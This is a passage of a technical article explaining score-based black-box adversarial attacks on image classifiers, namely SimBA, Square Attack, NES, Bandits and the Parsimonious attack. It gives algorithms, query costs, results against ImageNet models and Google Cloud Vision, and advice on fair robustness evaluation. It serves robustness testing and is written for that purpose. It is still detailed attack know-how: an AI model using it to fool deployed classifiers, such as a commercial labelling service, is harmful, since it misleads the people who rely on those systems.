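# Square Attack, SimBA and other score-based attacks that search without estimating gradients

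## What a score-based attack measures

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class. A score-based attack searches for such images by submitting images to the model and reading the scores it returns. It doesn't use the model's weights, so customers of a commercial recognition service can run it without access to them. Researchers also run these attacks on models whose weights they have, as a check on other methods.

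Early score-based attacks used the scores to estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image shifts the scores most. Several attacks from 2019, including SimBA and Square Attack, use a simpler method. They propose a change, query the model once or twice, and keep the change if it moves the scores toward a misclassification. Square Attack later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard package for measuring robustness.

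### Scores, balls and the margin

A classifier takes an image $x$ as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a 299 by 299 colour image, $d$ is 268,203. The classifier returns one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores may be probabilities, which add up to one, or logits, the raw outputs before they are normalised into probabilities.

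Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, set three conditions for an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ made from an image $x$ whose true class is $y$:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^d.$$

An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies $\hat{x}$, the perturbation $\hat{x} - x$ is small, and $\hat{x}$ is still a valid image. The norm determines what counts as small. The L-infinity ball of radius epsilon contains every image in which no component has moved by more than epsilon. With epsilon at 0.05, a component at 0.60 may end anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, while one at 0.98 may fall to 0.93 but can rise only to 1, the largest valid value. At a corner of this ball, every component has moved by exactly plus or minus epsilon. The L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a large change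 in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

L-infinity and L2 radii are on different scales. On a 299 by 299 image, a corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 is about 25.9 from the original in Euclidean distance, while a typical L2 radius for such images is 5.

To search for a wrong prediction, the tester needs a number that shows how close the model is to making one. The margin loss does this:

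$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

A model might give a photograph of a cat scores of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for fox. The margin is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. After a small perturbation, the scores are 0.43, 0.46 and 0.11. The margin is now −0.03, and the model classifies the photograph as a dog.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong class, so it has now succeeded. A targeted attack seeks one chosen class $t$. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the corresponding quantity for a targeted attack as $\max_{k \neq t} f_k - f_t$, which turns negative once the target has the top score. The altered cat image, now classified as a dog, is a success if the target was dog and a failure if it was fox.

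The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) lowers the probability of the true class instead of the margin. The two usually fall together, but not always. If the true class's score goes from 0.50 to 0.48 while the other two go from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.26 each, the true class becomes less probable but the margin grows from 0.20 to 0.22.

### Estimating a gradient, or only comparing scores

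A tester who has the model's weights would normally use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack. PGD computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the image, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, projects the result back into the ball of allowed perturbations, and repeats. Under the L-infinity norm, the step uses only the signs of the gradient, so every component moves by the same amount.

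Without the weights, the tester can approximate that gradient from score differences. The finite-difference method nudges one component by a small $\delta$, queries the model, and divides the change in the loss by $\delta$ to get the slope for that component. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, put the price at 268,204 queries for a 299 by 299 image, and all of that buys a single gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought to the problem, nudges all components at once. It draws $n$ random Gaussian directions $u_i$, queries the model a short distance $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along each, and weights each direction by the difference:

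$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i) \big]\, u_i.$$

The estimate is crude when $n$ is far below $d$, but PGD works even with crude gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's components and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. They also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for someone with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Their own attack, Bandits, therefore uses prior knowledge to get by with fewer queries. Gradients at successive steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good start for the next one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so one value can be used for a whole tile.

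Random search does without the estimate. Leonard Rastrigin introduced it as a general optimisation method in 1963, with steps drawn uniformly from a sphere of fixed radius. In an attack it runs as follows:

1. Start from some image in the ball and record its loss.
2. Draw a random change $\delta$, add it to the best image so far, and clip or project the result so that it stays in the ball and between 0 and 1.
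3. Query the model on this candidate. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the candidate becomes the new best image. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Stop when the margin turns negative or the queries run out.

On the cat photograph, the search starts at a margin of 0.32. The first candidate has a margin of 0.07, so it replaces the original. The search discards the second, at 0.11, because its margin is higher than 0.07. The third, at −0.03, ends the run because a negative margin means the model misclassifies the image. Each candidate modifies the best image found so far, so random search, despite its name, is not the same as sampling images at random from the ball.

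The rule depends only on which of two losses is larger. Each query also tests an image that could itself be the adversarial example, whereas most queries in NES go to probe points used only for the next gradient estimate. The difficulty lies in choosing $\delta$, and the attacks in this family differ most in how they choose it.

### What to fix before the first query

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows and may do. Results with different threat models are hard to compare even when the attack is the same, so an evaluator should first write down five things.

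- The norm, since a model can resist perturbations in one ball and fail in another.
- Epsilon, together with the pixel scale. An epsilon of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. Common L-infinity values are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.031 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 0.05 for ImageNet.
- The query budget per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 as standard on ImageNet. At the $1.50 per thousand queries that Guo and colleagues cite for Google's image service in 2019, an attack that spends the full budget costs $15 per image.
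- Which scores the tester can read: all of them, the top few, or none.
- The images. They should be ones that the model classifies correctly before any change, because an image that it already gets wrong would count as a free success.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on which scores are visible. In their work on limited information, Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier under three conditions. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the probabilities visible, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. An untargeted search needs only the two highest scores to compute the margin while the image is still correctly classified. A targeted search needs the score of the target class, which a service that lists only its top results may leave out.

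### Failure rate, average queries, median queries

Papers on these attacks report three figures. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack found no misclassified version within the query budget. The other two are the average and median number of queries, which by convention cover successful attacks only.

The average and median number of queries can differ widely, because most attacks succeed quickly but a few images take thousands of queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits on one ImageNet model, VGG-16-BN, the average was 394 queries and the median 36. Guo and colleagues found the same skew in their own attack and called the median much more representative. The median does better describe a typical image, but the average is still needed to work out the total number of queries for a whole test run.

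Leaving out the failures causes a worse problem, because an attack that fails on the hard images then appears to need few queries. The L-infinity results in *Prior Convictions*, on the Inception v3 classifier with a limit of 10,000 queries, show this. The last column is calculated from the published figures, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average on images that NES solved | Average with failures charged |
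|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | about 3,570 |
| Bandits, previous-step prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | about 2,730 |
| Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | about 1,530 |

On the usual average, NES needs slightly fewer queries than Bandits with one prior. But Bandits fails half as often, and it needs 30% fewer queries on the images that NES solved. A query count is nearly useless without the failure rate, and the fairest comparison uses only the images on which every attack succeeded.

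Evaluations of defences more often report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. It equals the accuracy on unaltered images times the attack's failure rate. If a model has 80% accuracy on unaltered images and the attack fails 60% of the time, its robust accuracy is 48%. This figure is an upper bound, because a better search might succeed on some of the images where this attack failed.

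### Gradient masking

The bound can be very loose when PGD is the only attack. If PGD fails, the ball may contain no adversarial examples, or it may contain many that the gradient does not lead to. The second case is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and warns that such models are often still vulnerable. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it more geometrically, as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

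A classifier can mask its gradients without being designed to. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers for marks on voting ballots and found some whose output was often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The probabilities were too close to 1 and 0 for floating-point numbers to represent the difference, so the computed gradient was zero and a gradient attack could make no progress. A search that compares the same rounded probabilities can get stuck too, so an evaluator who has the model should compare logits.

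Other cases come from the design of a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces them to operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, seven relied on one of these effects. The paper's attacks broke six completely and the other partially.

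Gradient masking is the reason to run an attack that needs no gradient even on a model whose weights are available, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends such attacks chiefly as a test for masking. Attacks that estimate gradients are a weaker test because, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, masking can affect finite-difference attacks too. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies the label "gradient-free" to SPSA, which approximates the gradient from a handful of random samples (16 in most of the paper's tests), so readers of an evaluation need to check which algorithm it used.

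Four attacks avoid that dependence to varying degrees. All four can be called "direct search" because they compare the scores of candidate images and never estimate a full gradient to step along. SimBA, from Guo and colleagues, picks one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and tries adding it to the image, then subtracting it if that fails. The attack that Moon, An and Song introduced in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) searches only the corners of the L-infinity ball, deciding block by block which pixels go up by epsilon and which go down. SignHunter, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), flips the signs of the whole perturbation, then of each half, then of each quarter and so on, and undoes any flip that makes the attack worse.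 Square Attack is a random search in which each proposal recolours a square at a random position, and the squares shrink as the query budget is used up.

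## SimBA: one basis direction at a time

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) starts from the original image and changes it in steps of a fixed length, each along one direction from a list that the tester prepares in advance. Guo and colleagues implemented it in fewer than 20 lines of code, and researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026.

### A single step

The list $Q$ holds orthonormal vectors, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Each one has as many components as the image, so the tester can add it to the image or subtract it. In the simplest list, each vector stands for one component of the image, such as the red value of the top left pixel.

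The tester also chooses a step size. Guo and colleagues write it as epsilon, the usual symbol for the radius of a ball, but here it is the length of one step and sets no limit on the whole perturbation. To keep the two apart, call the step size $s$. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Query the model on the original image and record the probability of the true class.
2. Draw a vector $q$ at random from $Q$ and strike it off the list.
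3. Add $sq$ to the current image and query the model. If the probability of the true class has fallen, keep the new image and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, subtract $sq$ from the current image and query again. If the probability has fallen, keep that image. If not, leave the image as it was. Return to step 2.
5. Stop when the model misclassifies the image, or when the queries run out.

The cat photograph from earlier starts with a probability of 0.62 for cat. Adding the first vector lowers it to 0.60, so SimBA keeps the change after one query. Adding the second raises it to 0.61, but subtracting it gives 0.59, so SimBA keeps the subtraction after two queries. Adding the third gives 0.60 and subtracting it gives 0.595. Both are higher than 0.59, so SimBA discards the vector. After five queries, SimBA has taken two steps and lowered the probability by 0.03.

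SimBA keeps the first sign that works and doesn't check whether the other sign would have worked better, since checking would take an extra query. For a targeted attack, the rule is the same except that a step must raise the probability of the target class.

A random direction is good enough because, over a short distance, the probability changes almost in proportion to the step. If adding a vector raises the probability, subtracting it will usually lower it. Guo and colleagues found that the average drop on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, was nearly linear in the step size. The first sign tried works about half the time, and they report between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update.

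### How far the image can move

After $T$ accepted steps, the perturbation is the sum of the chosen vectors, each multiplied by plus or minus $s$:

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t, \qquad \alpha_t \in \{+s, -s\}.$$

To get its length, multiply the sum by itself. The product of two different vectors is zero because they are perpendicular, and the product of a vector with itself is 1 because its length is 1. Only the squared step sizes remain:

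$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} \alpha_t \alpha_u\, q_t^\top q_u = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 = T s^2.$$

The L2 norm is therefore $s\sqrt{T}$. Discarded vectors add nothing to it, and clipping the image to $[0, 1]$ can only shorten the perturbation, so $s\sqrt{T}$ is an upper limit in practice.

The derivation also shows why SimBA draws vectors without replacement. Two perpendicular steps of 0.2 move the image by about 0.28. If SimBA drew the same vector twice, the two steps could add up to 0.4 or cancel and waste the queries.

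The step size sets the trade-off between queries and distance. Suppose a tester allows an L2 perturbation of 5 and uses the paper's step size of 0.2. Solving $0.2\sqrt{T} = 5$ gives a maximum of 625 accepted steps, or roughly 900 queries at 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step. Halving the step size to 0.1 would allow 2,500 steps, four times as many, but each would change the image less.

### Pixels or cosine waves

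The proof works for any orthonormal list, but the choice of list strongly affects the results. In the pixel basis, each step moves one colour value of one pixel by 0.2, a fifth of its full range. The 625 steps of the example would change only 0.4% of the 150,528 components of a 224 by 224 colour image, so the perturbation would consist of a few strong specks.

The alternative comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Each colour channel of an image is a grid of numbers. Any such grid, however complicated, is a weighted sum of patterns that rise and fall smoothly across it, and the transform finds the weights. For a channel of $n$ by $n$ pixels, the pattern with vertical frequency $u$ and horizontal frequency $v$ has the following value in row $i$ and column $j$, counting from zero:

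$$q_{u,v}(i,j) = c_u c_v \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2n}\right) \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2n}\right).$$

The constants $c_0 = \sqrt{1/n}$ and $c_k = \sqrt{2/n}$ for $k > 0$ give every pattern length 1. When both frequencies are zero, the pattern is flat, and adding it brightens the whole channel. When $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, it fades from one side to the other. At the highest frequencies, it alternates from pixel to pixel like a fine checkerboard. The $n^2$ patterns are all perpendicular to one another, so they can replace the single pixels in $Q$ without affecting the bound.

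A cosine step spreads the same length over the entire channel. At $n = 224$ and a step size of 0.2, no pixel changes by more than about 0.0018, which is less than half a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding will therefore erase the first step if a tester saves each query as an ordinary 8-bit image file.

SimBA-DCT, the version that uses these patterns, starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. Guo and colleagues chose low frequencies because earlier work had found that random low-frequency noise is more likely to fool a classifier. In their measurements on ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The low-frequency directions also produced steeper drops.

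Those percentages affect the worked example, because a discarded vector uses two queries without producing a step. If they held for a whole run, and each sign were equally likely to work, each accepted step would require about 1.5 queries with cosine waves and 2.2 with pixels. The 625 steps would then take about 1,400 queries in the pixel basis, well above the 900 calculated earlier.

### Results on ImageNet

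Guo and colleagues ran both versions against ResNet-50 on 1,000 images that it classified correctly. They allowed 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, each with a randomly chosen target class. An iteration tries one vector and uses one or two queries. The QL attack in their results is the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and AutoZOOM is another attack that estimates gradients.

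| Goal | Attack | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | QL attack | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Untargeted | Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| Untargeted | SimBA | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted | SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted | QL attack | 20,614 | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| Targeted | AutoZOOM | 13,525 | 26.74 | 100% |
| Targeted | SimBA | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
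| Targeted | SimBA-DCT | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

For untargeted SimBA-DCT, the paper's table gives an average of 1,283 queries while its text gives 1,232. The difference is too small to affect any comparison here.

SimBA needed about a third as many queries as Bandits and succeeded more often, but their success rates are hard to compare. Bandits' average norm of exactly 5.00 suggests that it ran with a limit of 5, whereas SimBA was limited only by the number of iterations. Some of SimBA's successes may therefore have norms above 5, even though its average is lower. The AutoZOOM figures are also hard to compare, because Guo and colleagues copied them from the AutoZOOM paper, which used a different classifier, Inception v3.

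On a typical image, SimBA needs fewer queries with cosine waves than with pixels. The median is 582 against 944 for untargeted attacks, and 4,854 against 7,038 for targeted ones. Yet SimBA-DCT has the higher targeted average, because it takes very many queries on a minority of images and never solves some of them. Guo and colleagues put the unsolved share at about 2.5% after 60,000 queries, although the 96.5% success rate in their table implies 3.5%. The pixel basis solved every image in the targeted attack. A tester who wants a tight bound on robustness could run SimBA-DCT first and then try pixels on the unsolved images.

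The advantage of cosine waves disappears on small images. Against a ResNet-50 trained on the 32 by 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, targeted attacks took an average of 322 queries with pixels and 353 with cosine waves, and both always succeeded. The difficulty of an attack also depends on the model. On ImageNet, DenseNet-121 was about as easy to attack as ResNet-50, but some images needed more than 10,000 queries on Inception v3.

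### A basis learned from another model

Guo and colleagues suggested that a better basis might improve SimBA. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto tested the idea with a variant called SimBA-PCA in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy* (2022). SimBA-PCA uses a surrogate model, a second classifier whose gradients the tester can compute, to find directions that classifiers tend to be sensitive to.

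They computed gradients of randomly chosen class scores on a sample of images and made them the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then gave perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the collected gradients each one accounts for. They used these directions as the list $Q$ and left the rest of the attack unchanged. As a control, they built another list from the images to test whether the main patterns in ordinary photographs would work as well.

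The gradient basis clearly beat both the pixel basis and the image basis, but a DCT basis of cosine waves with a well-chosen number of frequencies performed about as well and was sometimes slightly ahead. Lord and colleagues concluded that a tuned DCT basis already seems to be the limit of what one fixed list of directions can do. A tester with no surrogate can therefore get about the same performance from the DCT basis, which comes from a formula.

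A surrogate helps far more when the attack uses it again after each step. The main method in the same paper, GFCS, computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image and tests that direction as SimBA does, first adding it and then subtracting it. It needed a median of 4 queries on ResNet-50, with an L2 limit of about 12.3. The useful directions evidently differ from image to image, so a list drawn up in advance can't suit them all.

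### Google Cloud Vision, compression and visibility

In 2019, Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. It returned only the top concepts in an image, with their probabilities. They therefore counted an attack as successful when it removed the original top three concepts, and had SimBA minimise the highest probability among those three. In one example, "Weapon" and "Gun" replaced labels such as "Camera Accessory".

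In "Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks", SimBA succeeded against Google Cloud Vision on 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls per image, which would cost $7.50 per image at the price quoted in the paper. An attack that used only labels succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls. The 70% is a rough figure because the sample is small, and it describes the service as it was in 2019. The result does show that SimBA could work with an incomplete list of scores.

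An image that fools the model during the attack may not fool it after someone uploads it elsewhere. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) made 150 adversarial examples with each of several attacks, all meant to make the model classify a cat as a dog, and then compressed them as JPEG files. They counted an example as surviving if its score for the target class dropped by less than 0.05. Only three SimBA examples (2.00%) and two SimBA-DCT examples (1.33%) survived. The researchers attribute the better survival of other attacks to coarser patterns, which compression removes less easily. They compressed only finished images, so the test didn't measure how SimBA would do if every query had been compressed the same way during the search.

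The same study asked 127 people to rate how altered the images looked, on a scale from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Ratings of 0 or 1 made up 82% of the total for SimBA-DCT, close to the result for untouched photographs, but only 27% for SimBA with pixels, where more than half of the participants considered the changes very much visible. Guo and colleagues had called both kinds of perturbation imperceptible based on a few sample images. The survey is better evidence for the pixel basis, where a low L2 norm was evidently a poor predictor of what people notice.

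Software can detect cosine waves more easily than pixel changes, though. Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier on the frequency content of clean and attacked images. It detected 47% of the SimBA-DCT examples with no false alarms, but only 26% of the pixel examples, with some false alarms.

### Steps that stay, and a norm that grows

SimBA never reverses an accepted step. It chooses the sign of an early step when the image is still close to the original, and after several hundred more steps the opposite sign might lower the probability further. But SimBA has already removed that step's vector from its list, so it can't revisit the choice. Running the attack again with a different random order gives it another chance on each image, but requires a second set of queries.

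The algorithm also has no built-in limit on the size of the perturbation. With a step size of 0.2, the perturbation's L2 norm could reach 20 within the 10,000 iterations that Guo and colleagues allowed, four times the limit in the worked example. It could reach about 35 within the 30,000 iterations they allowed for targeted attacks.

This has led to some unfair comparisons. An evaluator may run SimBA without a limit and then count every result outside the ball as a failure. Lord and colleagues object that the search ignores the limit when run this way, and that the evaluator should build it in, which takes only a small change. Before each query, the attack checks the length of the candidate perturbation and, if it exceeds the limit $r$, multiplies the whole perturbation by $r$ divided by that length. This shrinks all the earlier steps slightly to make room for the new one, so the search can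 continue beyond the 625 steps of the example. Readers who see a poor result for SimBA under an L2 limit should check which procedure the evaluator followed.

The step size needs the same scrutiny. Lord and colleagues tested SimBA-ODS, a variant that takes its directions from random combinations of a surrogate's class scores. Raising the step size from the default 0.2 to 2.0 cut the median number of queries from 91.5 to 11 on ResNet-50 and from 275 to 36 on Inception v3. The success rate rose slightly on both. Such large steps probably suit SimBA-ODS because a surrogate supplies good directions. With an ordinary orthonormal list and an L2 limit of 5, only six steps of 2.0 would fit before the projection began to shrink them. Still, a tenfold change in one setting made more difference than many published improvements, so a comparison that leaves SimBA at its default may be a poor test of the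 method.

### Drifting between wrong classes

Because SimBA tracks only the true class, the probability it removes can spread thinly over the other 999 ImageNet classes, and the true class may remain the top prediction for a long time. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift. To counter it, they run the untargeted attack for a few iterations, then switch to a targeted attack on the leading wrong class.

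They tested it on 100 images per model with the DCT basis, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and 10,000 iterations. On ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70%. It rose much less on the other models, from 46% to 52% on ViT-B/16 (a transformer), from 85% to 90% on ResNet-18, and by a single image each on AlexNet and VGG-16. Counting each failure as 10,000 iterations, the average number of iterations across all five models fell by only 4.8%. The large gain therefore comes mostly from one model and one set of 100 images.

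The choice of target class strongly affects success, which dropped to 14% on ResNet-50 with a random target. Switching at any point from 5 to 500 iterations gave statistically indistinguishable results. SimBA always ended up targeting the class that already ranked second on the unaltered image. Targeting that class from the start gave 79% success in a further test, against 80% with the switch, so a tester can skip the first phase.

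A tester who can read the two highest scores can accept steps that lower the margin loss instead of the true class's probability, with no other change to the algorithm. The margin accounts for the leading wrong class at every query. Lord and colleagues used it in their own SimBA-style search.

Neither the switch nor a perfect choice of target helped SimBA against two adversarially trained ImageNet models. Every version that Tariolle and Yger ran succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded in under 100 iterations or failed entirely for most images, so a better direction could have helped in only a few cases.

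### SimBA under an L-infinity limit

SimBA was not designed for the L-infinity ball, which many robustness evaluations use. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) includes SimBA as a baseline with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Model | L-infinity radius | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
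| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.05 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |

SimBA is still an adequate attack on small images, but it fails on 15% to 20% of the ImageNet images. Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of them against the same Inception v3 model.

One reason may be that SimBA changes only a small fraction of the image's components when it uses the pixel basis. If the step size equals the L-infinity radius, SimBA stays within the ball because each component moves at most once. But at 1.5 queries per step, 10,000 queries change at most about 6,700 of the 268,203 components in a 299 by 299 image. The other 97% keep their original values, although the L-infinity limit would allow all of them to move by the full radius at once.

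## Parsimonious search over the corners of the L-infinity ball

SimBA leaves most of an image's components at their original values. The attack by Moon and colleagues, usually called the Parsimonious attack, moves every component by the full radius from its first query, so the search only has to choose the signs.

### Why only corners

The argument for this restriction starts from the loss. Parsimonious uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so an untargeted attack tries to make it as large as possible. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is roughly linear:

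$$\ell(x + \delta, y) \approx \ell(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad -\epsilon \leq \delta_i \leq \epsilon.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for component $i$. Each term of the sum depends on only one component, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$ when $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ when it is negative, so the best perturbation is a corner of the ball. For example, with slopes of 3, −1 and 0.5 and a radius of 0.05, the best changes are +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which raise the loss by 0.225.

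An attacker who knows the gradient can go straight to that corner, as in the fast gradient sign method, a one-step white-box attack. PGD solves the same linear problem at each step with a new gradient.

The real loss isn't linear, so the argument is only a heuristic. Raising a component by 0.02 might increase the loss while raising it by 0.05 decreases it again, in which case the best value lies inside the interval. Moon and colleagues supported the restriction by running PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 8/255. Most components ended at plus or minus the full radius, and results on ImageNet were similar. This is weaker evidence than it seems. PGD moves every component by the same amount at each step, so a component whose slope keeps its sign soon reaches the edge and stays there. The experiment therefore shows where PGD ends up, and some adversarial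 examples may lie elsewhere.

Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the limits on pixel values keep some components from moving by the full epsilon. The valid images in the ball still form a box, with some sides shortened, so the linear argument leads to the corners of that box.

Ignoring the interior of the ball can make an attack less successful. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, tested evolution strategies, which sample candidates and gradually shift their sampling toward the better ones. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, one such strategy succeeded on 94.0% of images when it could use the whole ball and on only 64.2% when it could use only corners. Parsimonious, which also uses only corners, succeeded on 100% in the same test, so misclassified corners evidently existed for all of those images and the evolution strategy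 failed to find many of them.

### Choosing a set of positions

A corner is a list of plus and minus signs, so an attacker can describe it by the set $S$ of positions that get plus epsilon. All other positions get minus epsilon. If $V$ is the set of all positions and $e_i$ is the image that is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the task is to find the $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = f\Big(x + \epsilon \sum_{i \in S} e_i - \epsilon \sum_{i \in V \setminus S} e_i\Big).$$

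For an untargeted attack, $f$ is the loss for the true class. For a targeted attack, it is minus the loss for the target class. One query evaluates $F$ on one set.

The attacker cannot try every set. Even with the positions grouped into 192 blocks, there are $2^{192}$ sets, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$, so the attacker needs a way to build a good set piece by piece.

The natural measure of a piece is its marginal gain, the increase in $F$ from adding position $e$ to the current set:

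$$\Delta(e \mid S) = F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S).$$

Adding a position to the set switches its perturbation from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$, a change of $2\epsilon$. If the loss were linear, the gain would always be $2\epsilon g_e$, whatever else was in the set. The attacker could then measure each gain once and keep the positions where it was positive. In a real network, the gain from one position depends on the signs of the others.

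### Submodularity and a two-pixel counterexample

Greedy methods, which keep adding the element with the largest gain, still work well if the gains only shrink as the set grows. This property is called submodularity. A function is submodular if, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and every element $e$ outside $B$,

$$\Delta(e \mid A) \geq \Delta(e \mid B).$$

Submodular functions have diminishing returns. For example, a new weather station adds less information to a dense network than to a sparse one. Mathematicians have proved that some greedy-style searches on these functions always reach at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value.

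$F$ is not submodular. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels that both start at 0, where epsilon is 1 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$.

| Set $S$ | Pixel values | $F(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | −1, −1 | 0.127 |
| {1} | +1, −1 | 0.693 |
| {2} | −1, +1 | 0.693 |
| {1, 2} | +1, +1 | 2.127 |

Adding pixel 2 raises the loss by 0.57 when the set is empty and by 1.43 when the set already contains pixel 1. This violates submodularity, under which the gain from adding an element cannot grow as the set grows. The gain grows here because the loss is almost flat when the model is confident in the right answer and steepens as that confidence falls.

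A greedy search still finds the best corner here because both gains are positive. The guarantee doesn't hold for a function that fails the definition, but a greedy search may still do well on it.

### What the approximation bound still gives

Moon and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows some departure from submodularity. It applies to a local optimum, meaning a set that no single insertion or deletion can improve. The submodularity index $\lambda$ measures the departure. For a set and two elements outside it, the relevant difference is the sum of the elements' separate gains minus the gain from adding both at once. The index is the lowest value of this difference over all sets and all pairs of elements outside them, or zero if the difference is never negative. In the two-pixel example, the index is 0.566 + 0.566 − 2.000 = −0.868.

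If $C$ is the best possible set and $S$ is a local optimum, then

$$2F(S) + F(V \setminus S) \geq F(C) + \xi\lambda,$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that depends on how $S$ and $C$ overlap. It follows that either $S$ or its complement, the corner with all signs reversed, reaches at least a third of $F(C) + \xi\lambda$. For a submodular function, $\lambda$ is zero and the guarantee is a third of the best possible loss.

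The proof assumes that $F$ is never negative. This holds for the cross-entropy loss in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack would need a constant added to $F$, which weakens the result. The guarantee also requires $F(C) + \xi\lambda$ to be at least zero, which is hard to satisfy because $\xi$ grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. With 192 blocks, 96 in each of $S$ and $C$ and 48 in both, the paper's formula gives $\xi$ = 9,168. If the best possible loss is 10, the guarantee no longer applies when $\lambda$ is below about −0.0011, and $\lambda$ in the two-pixel example is far below that.

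The bound therefore probably guarantees very little for a real network. The attack as run also has a query limit and makes only one pass at each block size, so it may not reach a local optimum. Experiments provide better support for greedy search. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Moon and colleagues found that greedy insertion alone reached about the same final loss as white-box PGD, and alternating insertion with deletion reached a slightly higher one.

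### Insertion and deletion with a heap

A plain greedy search would measure the gain of every block, insert the best one, then measure the remaining blocks again. With 192 blocks, inserting them all would take 192 + 191 + … + 1 = 18,528 queries, well over the usual limit of 10,000.

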